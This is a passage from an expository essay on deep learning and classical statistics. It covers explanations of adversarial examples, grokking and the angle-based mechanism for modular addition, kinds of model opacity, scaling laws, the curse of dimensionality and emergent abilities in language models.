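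In his second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for such patterns in linear models that separate trucks from frogs. No single pattern he examined was both useful and fragile, but a combination of many weak ones was, much like the sum in the invented example. He also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one counts as useful but not robust. The experiment with fixed classes rules out such mixtures as the explanation, because a network trained on them would have learned the wrong label for the useful part.

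Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled photographs even without the alterations. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs classified 49.7% of normal test photographs correctly. Wallace argued that the wrong labels carry information about what the original network had learned. Ilyas's group agreed but replied that this information could help on normal photographs only if the original network had learned something useful.

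Nakkiran (2019) raised the most serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that misled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These examples misled a further network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. When he repeated the fixed-class experiment with these images, the new network classified only 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, so the examples contained no pattern worth learning.

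He also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which a network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, and mislabeled a tenth of the training images. A simple linear rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but after a network had fitted almost every label, changes of 0.01 reversed its answers on almost all test images. Stopping training early gave a robust network. Fitting noise can therefore make a network fragile even when it hardly affects average accuracy.

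In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers accepted that some adversarial examples are mere errors. They claimed that removing these errors would not eliminate adversarial examples, because other examples come from patterns that do predict the label. The replies do not refute this narrower claim.

### The amount of data that robustness requires

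A statistician might also ask whether the networks had too few training examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied this in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. For example, suppose each image has 3,072 inputs. In one class the inputs follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and in the other class the signs are flipped. Every input also has added noise with a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled image as its weights makalmost no mistakes on new images. But if someone can change each input by 0.5, it gets about 94% of them wrong. If the weights are instead the average of ten images, the error rate under the same changes falls almost to zero.

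The extra images help because they average out the noise in the weights. With one image, the error in each weight is typically about three times the size of the true value. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary image, but an attacker can align the changes with every weight, including its error.

Schmidt's group proved a general version of this. With d inputs and noise that grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example can be enough for 99% accuracy, but resisting changes of a fixed size takes on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method. With some types of data, the extra examples are unnecessary. If every input is exactly +1 or −1, altered inputs can simply be rounded back to those values. This may be why researchers had more success with handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

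On CIFAR-10, Schmidt's group trained a network that classified nearly all its training photographs correctly even under attack. On test photographs, its accuracy was 47% under attack and about 87% without one. This is the familiar generalisation gap between training and test error, measured here under attack. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, showed that the additional examples used to narrow this gap need not have labels, because checking whether an answer stays the same after a small change does not require knowing the right answer. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models.

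### Features that share too few dimensions

Researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms have recently proposed another cause, called superposition. A hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and a feature such as fur or wheels corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer represents more than 500 features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Each active feature then adds a little to the measured strength of others.

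A normal photograph activates few features at once, so these errors stay small. A deliberately chosen change can activate many features slightly. For example, if 500 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.04 adds 1 to the reading for "cat". Small effects add up in the same way in the linear explanation, but there they come from pixels instead of features the network has built.

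In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. The inputs came in groups, one for each class, and the right answer was the group with the largest sum. When the hidden layer had fewer numbers than there were classes, small changes could mislead the network, and the directions of those changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When the layer had one number for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations among the inputs forced the networks to arrange their features alike.

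The group then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a network label a truck as a car also changed the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. With two numbers in the narrow layer, the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. So overlap between classes seems to explain little about the attacks when the layer is that wide.

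Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network easier to mislead, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image network, they had to rely on indirect signs, such as strong attacks activating 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as normal photographs did.

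This account could lend some support to the view that machine learning breaks with classical statistics, because a regression on fixed columns doesn't learn features. But Gorton and Lewis point out that compressed sensing, which statisticians helped to develop before deep learning took off, addresses a similar problem. It recovers many rarely active signals from a few measurements, and its guarantees hold for random interference but not for deliberately chosen interference.

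### Observations that would separate the explanations

Superposition cannot be the only cause, because the logistic regression that told 3s from 7s failed in the same way and had no hidden features to overlap. Stevinson's group claims only that superposition is sufficient to cause the failure.

The explanations make different predictions for deep networks. If fragile patterns in the data are the cause, a network with room for all its features should still be easy to mislead, and removing those patterns should help even if the overlaps between features stay the same. If superposition is the cause, reducing the overlaps should help even if the data stay the same. If the cause is too few examples, more data should help even if the overlaps don't change.

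Existing experiments do not settle this. Training on the rebuilt photographs of Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust, but may also have changed how the networks arranged their features. The narrow layers in Stevinson's image networks changed the overlaps directly, but the narrowest also cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 59%. A better experiment would vary superposition throughout a real network while keeping its data and accuracy fixed, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do that.

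### How robust image networks are in 2026

Image networks are still far from robust. The main defence is to train them on adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the strongest model classifies 70.7% of test photographs correctly and the weakest 43.2%. Networks without such training have almost no resistance. Nakkiran's standard attack of the same size succeeded against one 99.6% of the time.

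The strongest of those ten models dates from 2023. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for changes of this size, none published after 2024. The lack of newer models may reflect fading interest as much as a lack of progress. The scores also cover only one kind of limit on the changes, and *Auto-ART* reports that testing with several kinds exposes failures that testing with one kind misses.

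## A network that learned modular addition, and what makes a model opaque

Researchers cannot yet explain why image networks are so easy to mislead, partly because nobody knows in detail what a large image network computes. They do know in detail how some very small networks do arithmetic. These networks used a method no one had programmed, and they mastered it long after they had memorised their training examples. Statistics explains the delay fairly well but the method less well.

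Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. To add a and b with another number p in place of twelve, we divide their sum by p and keep the remainder.

### Learning long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete arithmetic tables. The networks were transformers with about 400,000 parameters each. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use a step called attention to combine information from different positions in the input. The researchers presented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

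In one run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of learning the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to master them. Power and colleagues called such late learning grokking.

The network's loss on the unseen divisions rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000. The usual practice is to stop training when the error on held-back data starts to rise, so a statistician, like most people, would probably have stopped early and concluded that the network could only memorise.

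Training on less data normally makes a model less accurate. Here the final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of sample sizes, but the training time grew quickly as the sample shrank. In a task about rearrangements of five objects, when the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed added 40% to 50% to the typical training time, so training on 25% took roughly five to eight times as long as training on 30%. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples, even when given 95% of the table.

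### Addition with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one attention layer and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, with weight decay. It soon fitted the training sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

The researchers worked out the network's method by examining its weights and the values inside it. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total. Angles suit this task because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, just as adding 113 leaves a number unchanged modulo 113.

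The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

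A cosine is never more than 1. When p is prime, this cosine equals 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means c is the right answer.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The angles for 5 and 4 are 257.1° and 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. Removing a full turn leaves 102.9°, the angle for 2. The table gives the scores at two frequencies.

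| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more when p is 113, because with one frequency the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

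### Evidence that the network uses this method

Nanda and colleagues tested their description of the network in several ways. The network produces a score for every combination of a, b and c, about 1.4 million in all. The researchers fitted these scores by least squares to the five cosines, with one coefficient for each frequency, and the fit explained 95% of the variance. When they replaced the network's scores with those from the fitted formula, the loss on unseen sums fell to about a fifth of its original value.

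For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

The best evidence comes from removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines from the hidden layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

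Similar networks gave broadly similar results. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Statistical explanations of the delay

The earlier regression on a single observation, with predictors 1 and 2 and outcome 5, can show the same kind of delay. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 2. We start gradient descent from (10, −10) with a step size of 0.02. Weight decay also shrinks both coefficients by 0.01% at each step.

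The prediction for the training example starts out wrong by 15, and each step removes about a tenth of the error. After about 50 steps, the prediction is within 0.1 of the right value. For a new case with predictors 2 and −1, the true outcome is 0, but the model at first predicts 30. The training example has no effect on this prediction, because it only moves the coefficients by multiples of (1, 2), and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 is zero. Only weight decay reduces the error, which takes about 57,000 steps to fall below 0.1.

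Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, the probability distributions over functions that Wilson also used. They induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding inputs that carried only spurious information. They suggest that it can happen in any model whose fitting depends on both error and complexity.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give a similar explanation for neural networks. They examine how loss varies with the overall size of the weights. Training loss is L-shaped, staying low once the weights are large enough, while test loss is U-shaped and low only at intermediate sizes. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately but predict well only after its weights have shrunk. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed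 it from arithmetic tasks.

Nanda and colleagues saw something like this inside their network. They tracked the trigonometric method as it formed by repeatedly measuring the loss with only the five frequencies and the loss without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. It then built up the trigonometric method until pass 9,400, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised solution had been adding noise that obscured the better one. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process. But the researchers could compute these measures only because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

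The size of the weights is probably only part of the explanation. Nanda's networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Their networks also learned almost as well when weight decay pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. One suggestion is that instabilities in training can themselves act as regularisation.

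### Why cosines?

The regression example works only because the true coefficients are the smallest ones that fit. If the true coefficients were (5, 0), weight decay would still pull the model to (1, 2), and it would never predict the new case correctly. An explanation based on weight size works only if a small solution is also correct, and it does not describe that solution. No one could learn from Miller's Gaussian processes that a transformer would add numbers by turning them into angles.

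Another statistical idea, the margin, comes closer to predicting the network's solution. The margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given overall size. Support vector machines have maximised margins since the 1990s. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that the trigonometric solution has the largest possible margin, and separate work that links large margins to grokking. A theorist could in principle have predicted the cosines, but the proof came after researchers had found them in the weights.

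Even so, the margin does not determine every detail. The same paper notes that other training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms. Networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for p = 113, while transformers used far fewer. Nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15, since relabelling the numbers turns one into the other, so the choice must depend on the random starting weights or on which sums happened to be in the training set.

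Multiplication shows how easily an analyst can make a network look more complicated than it is. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies about equally, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a poor choice of description. Modulo 7, for example, every number except zero is a power of 3: the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, we can add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9. Exponents repeat every six, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and 3³ is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the network uses a few frequencies to add the exponents.

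Power and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that a network cannot distinguish multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime p from addition modulo p − 1, because the symbols are arbitrary. Existing mathematics therefore predicted this result, but researchers still spent years describing the network in the wrong terms.

### Two kinds of opacity

People often call neural networks opaque without saying what they cannot find out about them. Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Nanda's network is no longer inference-opaque, but it is still partly training-opaque, because no one can say why training led it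 to use frequency 14.

Søgaard tests five properties that people have blamed for opacity. For each one, he takes a model that everyone can follow, such as a small decision tree, adds the property if the model lacks it, and considers whether the model becomes opaque. He also uses Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each input occurs in each class and combines the counts as if the inputs were independent.

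| Property | Example | Can we say why it gives an output? | Can we say how training shaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Naive Bayes with a million parameters | No | Yes |
| Continuous values | A small tree that splits on height and age | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinearity | A small tree whose answer depends on colour and shape together | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden variables | A small tree that uses mass, computed from volume and density | Yes | Yes |
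| Incremental training | A two-parameter network trained on examples in random order | Yes | No |

On this argument, a model can be opaque even if it is not a neural network and has no hidden layers. Naive Bayes is an example, although anyone can look up each of its parameters and recount it from the data. Suppose the model classifies film reviews. For a short review, we can explain that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. If the review is very long and thousands of words each matter a little, we can't keep them all in mind, and there may be no short list of words that decided the outcome.

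Critics may object that opacity comes from all five properties together. Søgaard replies that some random forests are large, use hidden variables and learn incrementally, yet people usually consider them transparent. This reply is weak because Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability, and Søgaard's own argument about size implies that a forest of hundreds of trees is hard to follow.

Size alone also cannot explain opacity. Nanda's network has more than 200,000 weights, and inspecting them one at a time would explain nothing, but five frequencies and three identities describe most of what it does. A large model is opaque when nobody has a short and accurate description of it, either because none exists or because nobody has found one. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He attributes opacity partly to people's inability to follow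 every relevant step and partly to the lack of informative higher-level descriptions.

Training-opacity can also arise without incremental training. Søgaard attributes it to incremental training because the final parameters can depend on the order of the examples, which developers rarely record. But Nanda's group used all the training sums at every step, so order had no effect, and it is still unexplained why the network uses the frequencies it does. Training can also be opaque because the result depends on the starting weights. Ridge regression avoids both problems because it has a single best solution, which gradient descent will reach from any starting point.

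### Whether this opacity is new to science

Scientists have long relied on things they don't fully understand. Boge and Grünke (2019) argue in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* that the opacity of machine learning is continuous with this practice. They discuss particle physics, where networks pick out rare collisions from a large background. They separate how a network learns from what physical pattern it has found.

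For the first question, they compare a network to a laboratory instrument. Physicists at CERN did not know the exact composition of a new layer of one of their detectors, so they used particle decays inside it to map the material. Researchers can study a network in a similar way. For the second, they draw a comparison with Johann Balmer, who in 1885 found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Nobody could explain the formula until quantum theory arrived decades later.

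Boge and Grünke also describe a way to find out what a network has learned. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network to detect a hypothetical new particle in simulated data, then reweighted the data so that a chosen variable carried no information. In one version of the test, the network did no better than chance once they evened out the reconstructed mass, so it must have relied on mass. In another version, it still did better than chance until they also evened out a variable related to the particles' angles. But they knew which variables to try because they had written the simulation. With an unknown particle, they could only have tried variables that someone had thought of.

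In the later *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, Boge (2022) puts more weight on the differences. Boge points out that each symbol in the equation for a swinging spring stands for something, such as friction, and that even a purely statistical model usually has parameters with a clear meaning, such as an average or a spread. In a deep network, only the inputs and outputs have a meaning in advance. Scientists may therefore make discoveries with a network without being able to form the concepts needed to explain them. In one example, researchers trained a small network on the text of old scientific papers and had it predict which materials would convert heat into electricity. Between 20% and 45% of its top 50 predictions came true over the following 3 to 18 years. The predictions did not come with a theory of why those materials work.

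Søgaard objects that other methods, such as support vector machines, are opaque in the same way. Researchers can also sometimes work out what the weights mean after training, as they did with the arithmetic networks. Boge allows for this, but holds that any such interpretation is a new model that the researchers have built. In Nanda's case, they already knew the rule the network had to follow and could use the existing mathematics of waves. A physicist with a network trained on unexplained data would have neither advantage.

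The comparison with Balmer is right in principle, since he too had a pattern without an explanation. But his formula fits on one line, so other physicists could work with it directly. A network with millions of weights gives scientists much less to start from. The difference is one of degree, but it could be large enough to change how they work. Boge and Grünke themselves noted in 2019 that we can ask a human scientist, but not a machine, what intuition led to a discovery.

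### Studying large models from the outside

Language models have far more weights than any network discussed so far, and researchers disagree about how to explain them. Su doubts that anyone will explain them from first principles. One reason he gives is their size. Another is that many different designs and training methods work about equally well, so there is no single correct system to analyse. Developers also change their models faster than theorists can study the old ones. He recommends studying language models as biologists study organisms, by measuring inputs and outputs and fitting simple statistical models to the measurements.

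One of his examples is watermarking, which marks text so that people can later tell that a model wrote it. In a simple version, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at random before each word, and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one half, the favoured words. Text written without the key would contain about 100 favoured words in every 200, give or take 7. The chance of it containing 140 is less than one in ten million. The test uses ordinary statistics and requires no knowledge of how the model chooses its words.

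Su expects a "mosaic" of many separate methods like this one, not a single theory. The approach is practical, but it leaves both of Søgaard's questions unanswered. Applied to the arithmetic network, it would have measured accuracy on unseen sums and recorded when that accuracy rose. This is useful to know, but it does not reveal the angles the network uses.

### A mechanics of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight at every step. The proposed "learning mechanics" would predict broad quantities, such as a network's average error, and leave out the details, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

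It has had some modest successes so far. One concerns the learning rate, which sets how far a network's weights move at each training step. Under the usual set-up, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so a rate that suits a small network is too high for a large one. A theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to rescale the weights and steps so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune the rate on a small network, which takes less computing, and use the same rate for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

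They see their project as continuing the statistical view. They accept Wilson's claim that deep networks favour simple functions, but they want to know how training produces this preference and how to measure simplicity. They list the question of measurement as open, and mention description length and weight size as candidate measures. An answer would also help explain why networks trained on real photographs compress so well.

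Simon and colleagues disagree with Su less than their title suggests. They concede that what theorists understand today is primitive compared with a language model, and do not expect to explain one soon. They and Su differ mainly over whether training has enough general regularities to justify a unified theory.

### Reading mechanisms from the weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do for other networks what Nanda's group did for modular addition. Of the three approaches, it is aimed most directly at inference-opacity, but it is also the most laborious. Nanda and colleagues did a great deal of manual work to understand one small network with one task, and the measures they devised do not apply to others.

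Researchers have since found recognisable mechanisms in large models, but Su considers these results local and partial. In 2026 Simon and colleagues described interpretability research as still largely qualitative, with people judging interpretations by whether they look right. The field has no agreed definition of a mechanism. It also relies on assumptions that may hold only in some networks. For example, the idea of superposition assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once.

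The researchers have divided into two camps. The ambitious camp still wants a full explanation of how networks work, while the pragmatic camp mostly looks for ways to intervene in particular cases, for which a partial account may be enough. Simon and colleagues hope that a mechanics of training will help the ambitious camp by showing when its assumptions hold. They compare it to evolution in biology, which explains how organs came to exist as well as what they do. For modular addition, such a theory would have to predict when grokking occurs and why one network learns frequency 14 and another does not.

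## Language models that gain abilities as they grow

Developers can train a few small language models and use them to estimate fairly accurately how well a much larger one will predict text. They are far worse at forecasting which tasks the larger model will be able to do. Some researchers see the sudden arrival of new abilities as evidence that deep learning is more than statistics, while others attribute the suddenness to the way people score the tests.

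### Fitting a model or teaching a student

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Barak compares fitting a statistical model to noisy data with teaching a student through instructions and exercises until the student can, for example, compute derivatives. Barak expects these two kinds of learning to differ in five ways.

| | Fitting a statistical model | Teaching a student |
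|---|---|---|
| Result | An estimate of one quantity | A skill that also helps with other tasks |
| More data, of more kinds | Can make the fit worse | Usually helps |
| Further effort | Brings finer and finer distinctions | Sometimes makes a concept "click" |
| Choice of method and material | Matters a great deal | Many textbooks lead to the same skill |
| Difficulty of examples | Often much the same | Varies, and students agree on what is hard |

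The third row is based on the fact that, in many statistical problems, reducing the error to ε takes about k/ε² examples, for some constant k. If n examples give 90% accuracy, reaching 95% takes about 3n more, because halving the error requires four times as many examples in total. On this view, extra data refines a model's answers but does not give it new abilities.

Barak accepts that the equations and code of deep learning match the first column, but thinks its behaviour is closer to the second. His main example is a network trained on images without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts. Researchers then fit a simple linear classifier to the network's internal representation. This representation works for many tasks and improves as the training images become more varied. Barak and his colleagues also joined the first layers of a network trained without labels to the last layers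 of one trained with them, and the combination lost little accuracy. He adds that engineers at Meta changed the optimisation method partway through training a large language model, much as a teacher might try another approach with a struggling student.

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Principal components regression, a standard statistical method, also builds a representation of the predictors without using the outcomes and then fits a simple model to it. Since 1960, psychologists have used statistical models of exams in which the chance of a right answer rises with the student's skill and falls with the question's difficulty. Barak describes networks and images in almost the same terms, though he concedes that the comparison with a human student is "hardly perfect".

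In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) emphasises what the two columns have in common. He argues that a single mechanism, the gradual correction of errors, drives language models, image generators and game-playing programs. For a language model, the target is the next word, which the text already contains. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised neural networks for treating learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling", which they thought too limited to produce systematic rules. They described the method correctly but greatly underestimated what it could do. Rothschild adds that error correction alone does not explain the results, because it needed new designs to succeed.

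Barak's strongest contrast is therefore the third, between steady refinement and abilities that arrive suddenly. Researchers have measured both in language models.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Within a family of similar models, the loss on new text falls in a regular way as developers add data, parameters or computation. For data, a common formula is

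loss = E + A/P^α

where P is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

For a collection of Wikipedia articles, α is about 0.14. Ten times as much text then removes about 28% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 140 times as much text. These gains are slow, but developers can plan around them. They also have to decide how to divide their resources, because parameters alone are a poor measure of scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model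 could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on exam questions, because its developers had used more text and filtered it better.

As of 2026, these laws remain dependable but largely unexplained. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design across realistic cases. A power law alone would not surprise a statistician, since the errors of many classical methods also fall as a power of the sample size, but the size of the exponent is harder to explain.

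### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose we want to estimate an unknown function of d inputs from n noisy readings, knowing only that the function is smooth. One method is to average the readings within a distance h of each new case. A wide neighbourhood adds bias, because the function changes across it. The squared bias is roughly h^(2s), where s is the smoothness, or roughly the number of derivatives the function has. The neighbourhood contains about n·h^d readings, so the variance is roughly 1/(n·h^d). The best h makes the two about equal, which gives

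error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s + d))

Very smooth functions require a more elaborate local fit than an average, but the formula is the same. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a better rate for every function of a given smoothness. The table shows the consequences for s = 2.

| Inputs (d) | Exponent | Error left after a million times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2% |
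| 30 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 59% |
| 3,072 | 0.0013 | 98% |

For a small CIFAR-10 photograph, shown in the last row, a million times more data would cut the error by only about 2%, and halving the error would take about 10²³¹ times more data. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, gives a geometric reason. The typical distance from one example to its nearest neighbour shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so a million times more photographs would shorten that distance by less than half a percent.

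Real networks improve much faster than this. The theorem is correct, but it covers the worst case, the hardest smooth functions. The functions that matter for photographs and text must be easier, so a statistician who used the worst case as a forecast would have wrongly given up on both.

### What makes images and text easier

Extra smoothness is not a plausible explanation. To get an exponent of 0.14 with 3,072 inputs, the function would need about 250 derivatives.

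Another idea is that photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. Most combinations of pixels look like static, and changes in lighting or viewpoint alter many pixels together. The number of inputs in the formula would then be the number of independent ways photographs vary. Favero notes that estimates for visual data are often in the tens or hundreds. At 30 the formula gives useful progress, but at 100 progress is still slow, so he doubts that this is the whole explanation.

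Locality is a more specific idea. If the target is a sum of contributions from small image patches, each three pixels by three in three colours, each contribution depends on only 27 inputs. Favero analysed convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width, where they become a form of regression with fixed predictors. He found that they can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target is local, because they adapt to its spatial scale. Statistical theory here explains quite directly why a network design succeeds.

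Language is also hierarchical, with words forming phrases and phrases forming sentences. Favero studied artificial data generated by simple grammars and found that the number of examples needed to learn them grows as a power of the number of inputs instead of exponentially. For 100 inputs, for example, 100³ is a million, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. However, simple grammars leave out much of real language, and this result does not give the exponent for real text.

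### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measurements. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n positions apart, the correlation falls as n^(−β).

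Correlations estimated from P tokens have a random error of about P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than this error, so the longest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its avoidable loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, which falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
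|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

A model needs about 3.4 times more text from TinyStories to double the useful distance. The researchers trained transformers on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range.

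A statistical account of deep learning should produce forecasts like this one, which has no constants adjusted to fit the learning curves. But Cagnetta's group estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting long passages directly would take far too much text. The experiments also reached useful distances of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The theory also assumes that the model learns quickly within the useful distance, which the group expects to be false for shallow networks and for regression with fixed predictors. It therefore doesn't explain how deep networks learn to use context so efficiently, which would be the hardest part to explain with classical statistics.

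### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of such abilities. Most appeared with few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question.

Arithmetic is the best-known example of an ability that language models gain as they grow. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest models did much better.

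The abilities of larger models were also hard to forecast from smaller ones. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that a different network design might be needed. Google's PaLM later succeeded with broadly the same design and 540 billion parameters.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come mainly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right, so the score is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

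| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

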